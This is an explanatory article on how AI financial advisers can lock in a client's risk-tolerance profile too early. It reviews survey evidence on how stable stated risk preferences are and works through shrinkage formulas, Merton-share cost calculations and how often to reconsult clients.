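# How AI financial advisers settle too early on a client's risk tolerance and goals, and how their advice can be revised

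## What an adviser needs to know about a client, and how one early answer can mislead it

An AI financial adviser is a computer program that asks people about their money and recommends how to invest it. Earlier ones, called robo-advisers, turn the answers to a short online questionnaire into a portfolio. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to converse in ordinary language. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now also directly ask general-purpose chat assistants how much of their savings should be in stocks.

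An AI adviser usually recommends a split between stocks and safer assets, meaning bonds and cash. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners’ Guide to Asset Allocation, Diversification, and Rebalancing* (2019), stocks have earned the most of the three over time, but large-company stocks as a group have lost money in about one year out of three. Bonds fluctuate less but also earn less. Cash rarely loses its face value, but inflation reduces what it can buy. No single split suits everybody, so the adviser has to find out about the client first. If it gets something wrong about the client, or something it got right later stops being true, its recommendation will be wrong even if it sounds sensible.

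### From a conversation to a portfolio

Elicitation means finding out a client's preferences and circumstances by asking. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) built an adviser for a laboratory experiment. They gave a small open model, Llama-3.1 8B, a list of things to find out, such as preferred industries and acceptable risk. The model asked one question at a time and, after each reply, checked whether the participant's answers so far covered the list. It ended the interview once they did, typically after about five minutes.

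A language model then condensed the answers into a client profile, a summary of a few short sentences that the adviser keeps and bases its advice on. For the personalised versions of the adviser, the researchers put this profile into the prompt, the text a model receives before it replies, in every later conversation. They did not reopen the interview. Some commercial assistants keep such notes in a memory that carries over from one conversation to the next, but their later advice also rests on a summary of what the client once said.

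That experiment dealt with individual companies, but models can recommend a split between stocks and safer assets from even less information. Bakshi and colleagues gave models a household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, plus its answer to one question about financial risk, and each model returned a percentage to hold in stocks.

Gaps in a client's profile can also skew the advice. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) compares what models recommend by default and found that each has its own leaning. Google's Gemini gave moderately risky and very consistent recommendations, Meta's Llama gave more cautious ones, and OpenAI's GPT gave moderately aggressive ones that varied the most. All of the models adjusted their recommendations when told about a client, to differing degrees. So if a profile leaves something out, the model may well fall back on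 its own leaning.

### Willingness to lose money and ability to lose it

Risk tolerance is how much risk of loss a client is willing to take. Advisers usually measure it by asking the client, for instance, which of four statements fits best, ranging from taking substantial risks for substantial returns to taking none. Risk capacity is how much loss the client can afford, given income, savings, age and when the money is needed. The two often differ. A retired couple with generous pensions may be unwilling to accept even a small loss they could easily afford, while a young person may be willing to gamble next month's rent.

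Usage varies, and the Commission's guide includes both ability and willingness in "risk tolerance". It is worth separating them because an adviser learns about them in different ways. According to Bakshi and colleagues, willingness is for the client to state, while age, income and wealth affect capacity. An adviser can work out from a bank balance that a client cannot afford a loss, but not that the client would not mind one.

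Davies (2017), in *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, argues that capacity matters far more than tolerance for most investors, because what they will need to spend is large compared with what they own. According to Davies, the industry nonetheless concentrates on tolerance because it is easier to measure. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide from the professional body for investment managers, makes capacity a limit. Needing the money within five years is enough by itself to make a client's ability to take risk low, and low ability limits the portfolio's risk, however bold the client feels.

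Suitability is the requirement that advice fit the client's goals, circumstances and risk tolerance. It is a legal duty in the European Union, and Mondaq's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution only requirements* lists the client's financial ability to bear the risk among its conditions. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, say suitable advice must reflect risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash. They grant that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact portfolio, but a rule that relies on one of these inputs and largely ignores the rest cannot be right, whichever portfolio is best.

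### Settling too early

Premature lock-in means both settling on a client profile too early and continuing to use it after the client has given reason to revise it. An adviser has to start somewhere, and a rough first profile does little lasting harm if the adviser keeps correcting it.

The problem is older than language models. Davies complains that firms ask many questions at the outset, fit a solution to the client's circumstances, opinions and emotional state on that one day, and then treat it as right, sometimes for many years. Davies would rather ask little at the start and add to the profile at every later contact. In this scheme, risk tolerance is the stable part of the profile and needs only an occasional refresh, while goals and capacity change all the time.

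This depends on measuring the core properly, which for Davies means using a tested psychometric questionnaire. A single question is less reliable. In a US panel that Bakshi and colleagues use, 41% of households picked a different statement two years later. A person's answers can vary even if their attitude to risk is fairly stable, so an adviser that hears a new answer has to work out whether the client's attitude has changed.

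### Four reasons for saying something new

Suppose a client says in January that they are fine with taking substantial risks, and in March that they would rather not lose much. An adviser could interpret this in at least four ways.

**The earlier answer was a mistake.** The client may have misread the question, ticked the wrong box or not known the vocabulary. Takayanagi and colleagues saw participants confuse growth stocks, whose companies investors expect to grow quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company is worth. If the client says the old answer was wrong, that is a correction. The adviser should discard the old answer and redo any advice based on it, since it never described the client. The new answer can also be the mistake, in which case the old one should stand.

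**The client's preference has changed.** The January answer was right when the client gave it, so the adviser should follow the new one from now on without treating the earlier advice as an error. Such changes do happen, though it is hard to say how often. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* (2022) cites studies in which natural disasters, financial crises and violence shifted people's attitudes to risk. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports mixed findings for the pandemic itself. One of the more careful studies it reviews followed 598 undergraduates in Atlanta and found that they went from being roughly indifferent to risk towards avoiding it.

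**The client's goals or circumstances have changed.** A new baby, a lost job or a planned purchase alters what the client can afford to lose, but may leave their willingness to take risk unchanged. According to the Commission's guide, a change in time horizon is the most common reason for changing a portfolio. Clients seldom present such changes as instructions to their adviser. Instead, they mention a new job while asking about something else. This is an implied change, meaning one that follows from what the client says without being stated. The adviser should ask about amounts and dates and recalculate the client's capacity for loss, but leave the recorded risk tolerance unchanged.

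**The client is in a passing mood.** For example, stocks have just dropped and the client is frightened. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017) surveyed clients of an Italian bank repeatedly and found them substantially more averse to risk after the 2008 crisis. Changes in wealth or expected income did not explain the increase, but fear might. The paper's 2013 version also reported a laboratory test of whether fear alone could have this effect. People who had watched a horror film would accept a sure sum 27% smaller in place of a risky bet than people who had not.

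Davies's motto for such moods is "mitigate, not appease". The adviser should explain, reassure and put the fall in long-term perspective, because selling in a fright locks in the loss. Small concessions, such as holding a few more familiar assets, are acceptable if they keep the client invested. This is good advice when the mood passes, but the bank study shows how hard that is to know in advance. A client whose caution outlasts the crisis has changed preference, and an adviser who keeps soothing that client is ignoring the change. Asking again once markets have calmed would probably distinguish a passing mood from a changed preference better than any close reading of the first frightened message.

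A client's wording often won't show whether a new answer is a mistake or a genuine change. Bakshi and colleagues scripted two clients who each gave an answer one step away from their previous one. One had picked the wrong statement, and the other had changed the answer on purpose. Until the clients explained themselves, the model received exactly the same text in both cases, so even a perfect model could not have told them apart. But it could ask a clarifying question to find out which had happened.

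### A home deposit in two years

A change in a client's circumstances can matter a great deal even if their risk tolerance stays the same. For example, a client who is comfortable with risk has $50,000 saved for retirement, which is decades away. The adviser recommends putting 70% ($35,000) in stocks and the other $15,000 in safer assets. Some weeks later, the client mentions planning to buy a home in two years, using $40,000 of these savings as the deposit.

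If stocks then fall by 30%, the $35,000 shrinks to $24,500. With the safer $15,000, the client has $39,500, which is $500 short of the deposit and leaves nothing for retirement. The adviser could instead set aside the $40,000 in cash and still put 70% of the remaining $10,000 in stocks. The same fall would then reduce the $7,000 in stocks by $2,100 and leave $47,900 in total, enough for the deposit with $7,900 to spare. The table adds a third plan, moving everything to cash, and shows what happens if stocks rise. It excludes interest and new savings.

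| Plan | In stocks | Total if stocks fall 30% | Total if stocks rise 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the old plan | $35,000 | $39,500 | $60,500 |
| Deposit in cash, 70% of the rest in stocks | $7,000 | $47,900 | $52,100 |
| Everything in cash | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In a good market, protecting the deposit leaves the client $8,400 poorer than under the old plan. The usual guidance is to accept the lower return when the money has a fixed purpose and is needed soon. *Should I save or invest*, from the UK's government-backed guidance service MoneyHelper, recommends cash as a general rule for anything planned within five years, because the client may need the money when the market is down.

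Over the whole $50,000, the share in stocks has dropped from 70% to 14%. The client is as willing to take risks as before, and the retirement money is still invested that way, but the overall portfolio now looks like a timid person's. An adviser that keeps a single risk score has no good way to record this. Leaving the score unchanged would endanger the deposit, while lowering it would wrongly make the retirement investments more cautious as well.

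How much a goal should change the portfolio also depends on how firm the plan is. Davies imagines an investor with $1 million and vague thoughts of spending half of it on a second home in 12 years. That plan should hardly affect the portfolio yet, since the investor could buy something smaller, wait, or give up the idea. For the same reason, Davies dislikes dividing savings into a separate pot for each goal, because that makes it harder to move money when priorities change. CFA Institute, by contrast, wants a separate risk profile for each goal, and Morningstar's *What's the difference between risk tolerance and risk capacity?* suggests splitting the portfolio by time horizon for clients who like risk but need money soon. The choice between these approaches matters little for a firm purchase two years away, since both would take most of the $40,000 out of stocks. It would matter if the client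 had said only that a home might be nice one day, so the adviser should ask how firm the plan is.

A language model may give the purchase too little weight. Ross and Lo gave 1,000 invented client profiles to four OpenAI models and found that stated risk tolerance had the most influence on the recommended portfolios, far more than the investment timeline, though the largest of the newer models weighted the facts more evenly. Their profiles included every fact from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether a purchase mentioned halfway through a conversation would get less weight, or more because it is new.

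### Two opposite failures

An adviser can fail this client by keeping an outdated profile. It learns about the home but keeps recommending 70% in stocks, because the profile still reads "retirement, comfortable with risk".

The opposite failure is to follow the latest answer too closely. The adviser hears about the home, decides that the client has become cautious, and moves the retirement money into cash too. Over the decades to retirement, this leaves the $10,000 exposed to inflation with little chance to grow, although it looks like a good decision if stocks fall, as the bottom row of the table shows. The same adviser would also sell after every frightening headline and rebuild the portfolio whenever the client ticked the wrong box by mistake.

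Fixing one of these failures can cause the other. An adviser that gives each new statement less weight will be steadier but slower to notice the home. Bakshi and colleagues warn that when a client's stated caution is real, discounting the answer means overriding the client. They also see a flaw in the usual way of testing advisers, in which developers vary an invented client's details and check that the advice changes sensibly. This rewards the same sensitivity that lets a stray answer affect the advice. But an adviser that ignored its clients would get a top score on a test that looked only for steady advice. Evidence about these systems has to be checked for both failures, which requires at least one client whose new statement should change the portfolio and another whose new statement should not.

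## Surveys that ask the same people twice

How seriously an adviser should take a client's new answer depends partly on how often people's answers change anyway. Researchers study this by asking the same people the same question twice. Retest reliability is how closely the two sets of answers agree, given here as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 means the first answers don't help predict the second.

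### How far a single answer moves

The US Federal Reserve interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009 for its Survey of Consumer Finances. Both times it asked which of four statements about financial risk, from taking substantial risk to taking none, fitted them best. Either spouse could answer for a couple, so Bakshi and colleagues kept only the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times.

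The retest correlation was 0.47. Although 41% chose a different statement, most of them moved by a single step, and only 7.5% of all households moved by two or more. The average rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, even though the 2008 crisis fell between the interviews. So households did not all shift together, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that an average can stay steady when real changes in opposite directions cancel out.

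The correlation and the share who changed measure different things. If every client dropped one point on a long scale, every answer would change but the correlation would still be perfect. An adviser should consider both, since it needs to know whether a client is bolder than most and how much risk to recommend.

The crisis makes the American figures hard to interpret, but the Basel–Berlin Risk Study had no such event between its two surveys. Participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and some rated it again six months later. Bakshi and colleagues used the answers of 171 people from both cities. The correlation between their two ratings was 0.57, and 36% changed their rating by two points or more. In the Berlin group, one person in six changed it by at least three points. An adviser that treated every change of two points or more as a real shift in risk tolerance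 would respond to about a third of its clients after six months without a crisis.

Younger people's answers are less stable than older people's. Among American households with at least $5,000 in financial assets, 53% of those under 40 changed their answer, against 34% of those aged 60 and over. The gap between the poorest third (48%) and the richest third (40%) was smaller. Young people may know less about investing when they first answer, or their lives may change more in two years. Either way, a young client's past answer deserves less confidence than an older client's.

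### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

Both surveys left a two-year gap and give little information about what happened to people in between. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, collecting 83,024 ratings, so that they could simulate realistic users for a test of AI assistants. In each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences on matters such as food, work, planning and risk. They also described something new that they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. At the following survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again.

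An event counted as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this test, and the ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. The result depends heavily on the cut-off, as the table shows.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events followed by such moves in two to five ratings |
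|---|---:|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these shifts would have occurred without the event, because people's ratings change even when nothing happens. Cases where the planned event was delayed or cancelled could show by how much, but Li and colleagues left them out of the estimate. The participants had also picked preferences that they expected the event to affect. Nearly all of them were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they poorly represent people approaching retirement.

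With those reservations, the study is useful for judging how an adviser should treat news about a client's life. About one in six planned events was followed by a large shift in related preferences. An adviser that assumes the client has changed after such an event will therefore usually be wrong, though one that never checks will sometimes be left with an outdated profile.

### Error in the answers

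Economists disagree about how much of the change in people's answers about risk is real. One side relies on the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that avoids vague words like "substantial". It asks people to imagine that they are the family's only earner and have a secure job. They can take a new job with an even chance of doubling the family's income for life or cutting it by a third. The survey then asks anyone who accepts about a possible cut of one half, and anyone who declines about a cut of one fifth.

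*Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) reports a correlation of only 0.27 between the answers 693 people gave to this question in 1992 and in 1994. Almost half of them switched category. Although the question is precise, imagining a gamble over a lifetime's income is hard, and this difficulty may have reduced the consistency of the answers more than the precision improved it.

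The economists modelled each answer as the person's true risk tolerance plus two errors, one that is new each time, like a slip in arithmetic, and one that recurs whenever the person hears the same wording. They could estimate the recurring error because the survey later reworded the question. In the original version, people who disliked change could turn down the new job for that reason alone, so the reworded version made both jobs new.

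By their estimates, true differences between people account for only about 18% of the variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Error that is new each time accounts for about 64%, and recurring error for the other 18%. A retest doesn't reveal recurring error, because a client who misunderstands a question the same way both times looks reliable.

This is weaker evidence against real change than it seems. Kimball and colleagues assumed that a person's risk tolerance never changes so that they could separate preference from error. They therefore counted any real change between 1992 and 1994 as error.

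In *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, Sahm (2007) relaxed that assumption by letting risk tolerance vary with age, income, wealth, job loss, illness and the state of the economy. The study used answers collected between 1992 and 2002 from 12,003 people aged 45 to 70. Stable differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation in risk tolerance that the recorded facts about people and the economy could predict.

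That figure is weaker support for stability than it sounds, because the systematic part is only about 5% of the total variance, calculated from the spreads that Sahm reports. Lasting differences that the recorded facts do not explain make up about 17%. The remaining 78% or so is temporary variation with no recorded cause, all of which Sahm's model counts as error.

Some of the variation in answers is clearly error. Respondents said during the interviews that the questions were hard, and answers varied more among people who had not finished high school. They also varied more among people with less income and wealth, which fits the error explanation, though poorer people may also have less settled lives. Sahm concedes that the supposed error may include short-lived shifts in preference that affect what people do. Such a shift could matter to an adviser if the client sells everything during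 it.

### Changes that were real

The strongest evidence of real change comes from the Italian bank clients whom Guiso and colleagues surveyed before and after the 2008 crisis. The researchers modelled one question on the American question with four statements. Among the 666 clients who answered in both 2007 and 2009, the share choosing the most cautious statement, low return and no risk, rose from 16% to 43%.

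A second question asked clients what sure sum they would accept instead of an even chance of winning 10,000 euros or nothing, a gamble worth 5,000 euros on average. In 2007 the average client would give up 973 euros of that expected value to avoid the gamble, rising to 2,215 euros in 2009. Gloomier forecasts for the stock market cannot directly explain the increase, because the odds were given in the question. Investment losses cannot directly explain it either, since the 295 clients who had lost nothing on their investments showed a similar rise, from 649 to 2,260 euros.

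Random error would push answers in both directions, but these moved mostly toward caution. Of the clients who had chosen the second most cautious statement in 2007, 44% moved to the most cautious and 9.5% to a bolder one. Behaviour also changed, though less clearly. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients who had switched to a more cautious statement sold risky assets at an average net rate of 5.2% a month, compared with 2.1% for the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

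It is puzzling that the American average barely moved over the same two years, on a very similar question. The surveys differed in country, in exact wording and in the kind of household they covered, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Other studies of whether risk tolerance moves with the stock market also disagree:

- Guillemette and Finke (2014) found little monthly variation in average scores on a risk questionnaire despite large swings in share prices. They used 341,782 scores from January 2007 to May 2012, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Do risk tolerance scores plummet to zero, then rise as the market recovers?* (2014). These are averages over whoever filled in the questionnaire that month, so they reveal little about how far any one person moved.
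- Rabbani, Grable and Heo, in *Stock Market Volatility and Changes in Financial Risk Tolerance During the Great Recession*, found only modest changes in scores.
- Yao and Curl (2011), in *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?*, used the Health and Retirement Study up to 2006 and found that risk tolerance tended to rise and fall with the market.

Sahm found a similar pattern in the same survey. A ten-point rise in an index of consumer confidence was associated with a 9% rise in risk tolerance, but confidence a year earlier made no detectable difference. This suggests that much of the change in risk tolerance as the economy moves is temporary, though the Italian survey cannot show whether fear after a crash fades as quickly.

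In Sahm's data, estimated risk tolerance fell by 6% after a person's first job loss through a closure or layoff and by 9% after a first diagnosis of a serious illness, but neither fall was clearly different from zero. Answers given before these events made up 13% and 17% of the total, respectively. Among people who took part in every wave of the survey, the estimated falls were larger, at 11% and 15%, and the fall after a diagnosis was statistically significant. Changes in income and wealth had no discernible effect.

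So in this age group, events that reduce what people can afford to lose are fairly common, but they seem to change people's willingness to take risks only modestly. This is a reason to treat a job loss as a change in risk capacity rather than in risk tolerance.

### How much of the movement is error

Bakshi and colleagues estimate that 60% to 80% of the variance in how American answers changed between 2007 and 2009 was error. If answers are equally spread out on both occasions, the variance of the change is proportional to one minus the retest correlation. For the two-year American panel, that is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. Assuming that any change over six months without a crisis is error, the Basel–Berlin correlation of 0.57 implies that error accounts for 0.43, which is 81% of 0.53. If the true short-term reliability is instead 0.68, the average for measures of stated willingness to take risk in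 that study, error accounts for 0.32, or 60%.

This is a reasonable first estimate, but it applies a figure for error from people in two European cities, measured on a different scale, to American households. If some of the Basel and Berlin participants really did change their minds within six months, the estimate of error is too high. It also doesn't follow that 60% to 80% of the people who changed their answer had made a mistake, because variance gives large changes extra weight and one person's new answer can be partly error and partly a change of mind.

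*Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018), a review of the wider literature, describes risk preferences as persistent and "moderately stable", but not stable enough to support the usual assumption in economics that they never change. It proposes treating a person's risk preference as a range around a fairly steady average, and says that ageing, economic shocks, emotion and stress shift the preference in systematic ways. This model fits both the Italian and the American results better than a fixed preference would.

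The stability of risk preference also depends on how researchers measure it. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. People's reports about themselves were more stable over time than their behaviour in tests, although this varied with age and the kind of risk. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another. An adviser can't solve the problem by replacing the question with a game meant to reveal the client's true attitude, because the game may give less stable results and may measure something else.

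### What two answers cannot settle

Suppose someone says in 2007 that they would take above-average risks, and in 2009 that they would take only average ones. A survey with two waves records the same pair of answers whether the first answer was a mistake, the second was a mistake, or the person became more cautious. Larger samples give a better estimate of how common error is in the population, but they do not show which of the three happened to this person.

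Even the Italian survey, in which the overall shift is hard to dismiss, has this limitation. Guiso and colleagues measured each client's risk aversion in two ways. Both measures show that the group changed, but the changes in the two correlated at only 0.12, so a client's move to a more cautious statement was a poor guide to whether the same client had also become warier of the gamble.

A third answer would help show whether the client has changed. If the client returns to the original answer, the second was probably a slip or a passing mood. If the client repeats the new answer, a lasting change becomes more likely. However, few surveys have a third answer from many people, and only 8% of Sahm's sample answered in three or more waves.

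Researchers can also ask people why their answers changed. Li and colleagues invited participants to explain any rating that differed by at least two points from their earlier prediction. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but an adviser can get an explanation in the same conversation, whereas a third answer may take months.

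## Theory of how far advice should move when a client's answer changes

When a client's second answer differs from the first, an adviser usually has to recommend something before getting a third. The adviser can use statistics to make a best guess at the attitude behind the latest answer, and portfolio theory to estimate how much worse off the client would be if that guess were wrong.

### Estimating the attitude behind an answer

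Bakshi and colleagues adapt a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in 1927 for interpreting test scores. A pupil with an unusually high score probably had some luck, so the best guess at the pupil's ability lies between the score and the class average. Similarly, the best guess at a client's attitude to risk lies between the client's answer and the answer that people in similar circumstances tend to give. If the four statements in the US survey run from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk, the formula is:

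estimate = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

- x is the client's answer, which equals the client's true attitude plus random error.
- m is the answer that facts about the client, such as age and income, predict.
- ρ (rho) is the reliability of the answer, meaning the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from their true attitudes. The retest correlation serves as the measure of it.
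- R² is the share of the variance in answers that the facts predict.
- λ (lambda) is the weight that the adviser should give to the gap between the answer and the prediction.

To derive λ, suppose the variance in answers is 100 units. The retest correlation in the US panel is 0.47, so true attitudes account for 47 units and error for 53. The facts predict 21 units (R² = 0.21), all of which must come from true attitudes, because random error is unrelated to age or wealth. Of the 79 units the facts don't predict, 26 are attitude and 53 are error. So when a client's answer differs from the prediction, on average 26/79 of the difference is real, and λ is 0.33. Allowing for sampling error, λ is between 0.28 and 0.38.

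For example, suppose the facts about a client predict an answer of 3. If the client answers 3, the estimate is 3. If the client answers 2, the estimate is 2.67. A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the estimate by a third of a level.

An adviser that knows nothing else about the client has an R² of zero, so λ equals ρ and the answer gets more weight, 0.47. If the facts predicted all the real variation in people's attitudes, λ would be zero and asking would add no information.

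The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the client's true attitude and to the facts, which can't be quite right, because a client who truly belongs at 1, the lowest score, can only err upwards. Using the same λ for every client also probably gives too much weight to the noisier answers that Sahm found among people with less wealth and schooling. The retest correlation understates reliability if some clients' attitudes changed between tests, but overstates it if clients repeat their errors.

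The four statements may not be evenly spaced either. When Bakshi and colleagues treated them as rough divisions of a continuous scale, λ was 0.40. The table shows how much the assumed reliability matters if R² stays at 0.21.

| Assumed reliability (ρ) | Weight on the answer (λ) |
|---:|---:|
| 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |

The second row uses the six-month correlation from the Basel and Berlin study, and the third uses that study's average for measures of stated willingness. Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question that reaches 0.80. Applying λ directly to a portfolio also assumes that each level of attitude adds the same amount to the stock share. The AI models that Bakshi and colleagues audited moved their advice considerably further than a λ of 0.33 would justify.

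### Why the estimate fails a client who has changed

The formula minimizes the average squared error over many clients, but its estimate for any one client can still be wrong. Suppose two clients both answered 3 last year and now answer 2, and the facts predict 3 for both. One picked the wrong statement and still belongs at 3. The other has become more cautious and now belongs at 2. The adviser's estimate for both is 2.67, which is slightly too cautious for the first client and much too bold for the second.

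Repeating the answer doesn't help the second client. If they answer 2 every year, an adviser that applies the formula to the latest answer will arrive at 2.67 each time.

An adviser that keeps old answers can be even slower to change its estimate. Bakshi and colleagues suggest averaging a returning client's answers, which makes sense if the attitude is stable, because the errors partly cancel. With the US figures, each of two answers gets a weight of about a quarter. The cautious client's first answer of 2 lowers the estimate only to 2.75, and it takes three such answers to lower it to 2.5.

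Asking several questions in one sitting avoids this problem, since all the answers describe the client's present attitude. In theory, three questions as good as the original would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73 if their errors were unrelated. But the errors may well be related, because a client who is frightened that day may let the fear affect all three answers.

### What an outdated portfolio costs

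A wrong estimate does harm through the portfolio it leads to. In 1969, the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson each published a solution to the problem of how much of an investor's wealth to hold in stocks. Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, a set of notes by economists at Johns Hopkins University, derives the resulting rule:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here w is the share of wealth in stocks, μ is the expected yearly return on stocks, and r is the return on a safe asset. The stock premium, μ − r, is the extra return expected for taking risk. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of yearly stock returns. If σ is 16%, returns fall within 16 percentage points of their average in about two years out of three.

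The remaining symbol, γ (gamma), is the client's risk aversion. To avoid the ups and downs of a portfolio, the client would give up a return of roughly ½γ times the variance of the portfolio's returns. For an all-stock portfolio with 16% volatility, that is about 2.6% a year if γ is 2 and 5.1% if γ is 4.

The rule balances this penalty against the expected gain. A portfolio with a share w in stocks is expected to earn w(μ − r) more than the safe asset, and the penalty for its risk is ½γσ²w². The gain grows in proportion to w but the penalty grows with w², so beyond some point adding more stocks makes the client worse off. At that point, the gain from the next dollar in stocks equals its penalty, so μ − r = γσ²w. Solving for w gives the rule.

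With a premium of 4% and volatility of 16%, a client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.04/(2 × 0.0256), or 78%, in stocks. A client with a risk aversion of 4 should hold half as much, 39%.

Rearranging the gain and the penalty also shows that holding a share w instead of the right share w* costs the client ½γσ²(w − w*)² of their wealth each year. Suppose a client's risk aversion rises from 2 to 4, which lowers the right share from 78% to 39%, but the adviser keeps recommending 78%. The cost is ½ × 4 × 0.0256 × 0.39², or about 0.78% a year, which is $391 on savings of $50,000.

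The $391 is what the client would have to receive each year, for certain, to make up for carrying the unwanted risk. It is not a loss from the account, which is expected to earn about 1.6 percentage points more a year with 78% in stocks than with 39%. A portfolio with 78% in stocks is expected to earn 3.1% a year more than the safe asset, but this client would need all of that 3.1% to make up for the risk, so they would be just as well off holding no stocks.

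Partial corrections help a lot because the cost depends on the square of the error. For a client who really changed, moving a third of the way, to 65%, reduces the cost to 0.35%. The same move costs just 0.04% for a client who only ticked the wrong box and whose risk aversion is still 2. The strongest argument for discounting changed answers is that it does very little harm to people who made a mistake, though people who really changed still bear almost half the cost of lock-in.

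In *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?*, Jensen and Nielsen (2016) studied a similar mismatch, in which two investors must share one portfolio, as members of many pension schemes do. They found that the losses can be significant when the investors' attitudes to risk differ, although some of the loss comes from a fixed rule for dividing the proceeds.

These figures depend on the assumed premium and volatility. Another version of the Johns Hopkins notes, *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, uses a premium of only 3% and volatility of 20%. The recommended shares fall to 38% and 19%, and the cost of staying at the higher share falls to 0.28% a year.

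The rule also simplifies a great deal. Elm Wealth, an investment manager, recommends it as a rule of thumb, but the firm's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024) concedes that some of Merton's assumptions are unrealistic, because investors do not adjust their holdings at every moment and share prices can jump instead of following a smooth random path. The rule also assumes that the safe interest rate is constant and that risk aversion does not depend on the client's wealth.

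Under these assumptions, the investment horizon also makes no difference. Expected gains and variance both grow in proportion to time, so time cancels out of the formula. The rule therefore gives the same stock share for money the client needs in two years as for money needed in thirty. This makes it unsuitable for a home deposit, which an adviser should set aside before applying the rule to the rest.

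Finally, the Johns Hopkins version assumes that the client has no earnings and faces no other risks. According to Econ-ARK, perfectly safe earnings are easy to add because they are equivalent to extra wealth today. Suppose a client near retirement has a risk aversion of 4, savings of $50,000 and secure future earnings worth another $50,000 today. The rule puts 39% of the combined $100,000 into stocks, which is 78% of the savings. If the client loses their job and those earnings, the rule puts only 39% of the savings into stocks, although the client's risk aversion is still 4.

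### How often to consult a client

If a client's attitude to risk changes over time, an adviser has to ask about it again periodically, but the new answer may reflect how the market has done lately. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2022) models how long a robo-adviser should wait between consultations.

In the model, a client's true risk aversion is the product of three factors. One rises with age, one depends on whether the economy is growing or in recession, and one reflects personal circumstances and jumps at random times. The adviser can track age and the economy on its own, but it learns about personal changes only by consulting the client.

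At each consultation, the client overstates their risk aversion if stocks have done worse than expected since the last consultation, and understates it if stocks have done better. The strength of this bias is β (beta). With a β of 4, returns that fall short of expectations by an average of 5 percentage points a month lead the client to overstate risk aversion by 22%. The adviser uses the reported figure without correcting for the bias, and adjusts it only for age and the economy until the next consultation.

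Waiting longer reduces the distortion because good and bad months average out, but it also leaves personal changes unnoticed for longer. Capponi and colleagues measure the combined error as the average percentage gap between the client's true risk tolerance (1/γ) and the figure the adviser uses. The right stock share is roughly proportional to 1/γ, so a 10% gap means the stock share is off by about 10%.

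For n months between consultations, their approximation to this error is:

√(2/π) × [(1 − q)b + q√(b² + s²)], where b = βσ/√n and q = p(n − 1)/2

In this formula, b is the typical distortion, which shrinks as n grows, and σ is now monthly volatility. The variable p is the monthly chance of a personal change, s is the typical size of such a change, and q is roughly the chance that one has happened since the last consultation. The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average error.

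Capponi and colleagues prove that exactly one interval between consultations minimises this approximate error. If the client had no bias, the adviser should consult them constantly, and if personal circumstances never affected risk aversion, it should ask only once. Otherwise, the best interval is longer when the client is more biased or the market more volatile, and shorter when personal changes are larger or more frequent.

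In some of their illustrative settings, there is a 5% chance of a personal change each month, a typical change raises or lowers risk aversion by more than half, yearly market volatility is 20% and β is 4. The formula then gives the following errors.

| Months between consultations | Average error in the adviser's figure |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

With these settings, asking roughly every four months is best, and asking every six months is only slightly worse. Asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. If a typical personal change altered risk aversion by only a fifth, the best interval would be nine or ten months. Sahm's small estimates for job loss and illness suggest that this smaller change may be more realistic, at least for older clients.

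The case for waiting depends on how clients form their biases. Capponi and colleagues assume that clients react to the average return since the last consultation. If a client instead reacts to last week's headlines, their answer will be equally distorted however long the adviser has waited.

An adviser could also correct for the bias. It knows how the market has done, so if it also knew β, it could remove the distortion from the client's answer and would not need to limit how often it asks. Capponi and colleagues suggest estimating β from the past trades of similar investors. Using that estimate would probably remove only part of the distortion for any individual client, but even a partial correction would make frequent questions less harmful.

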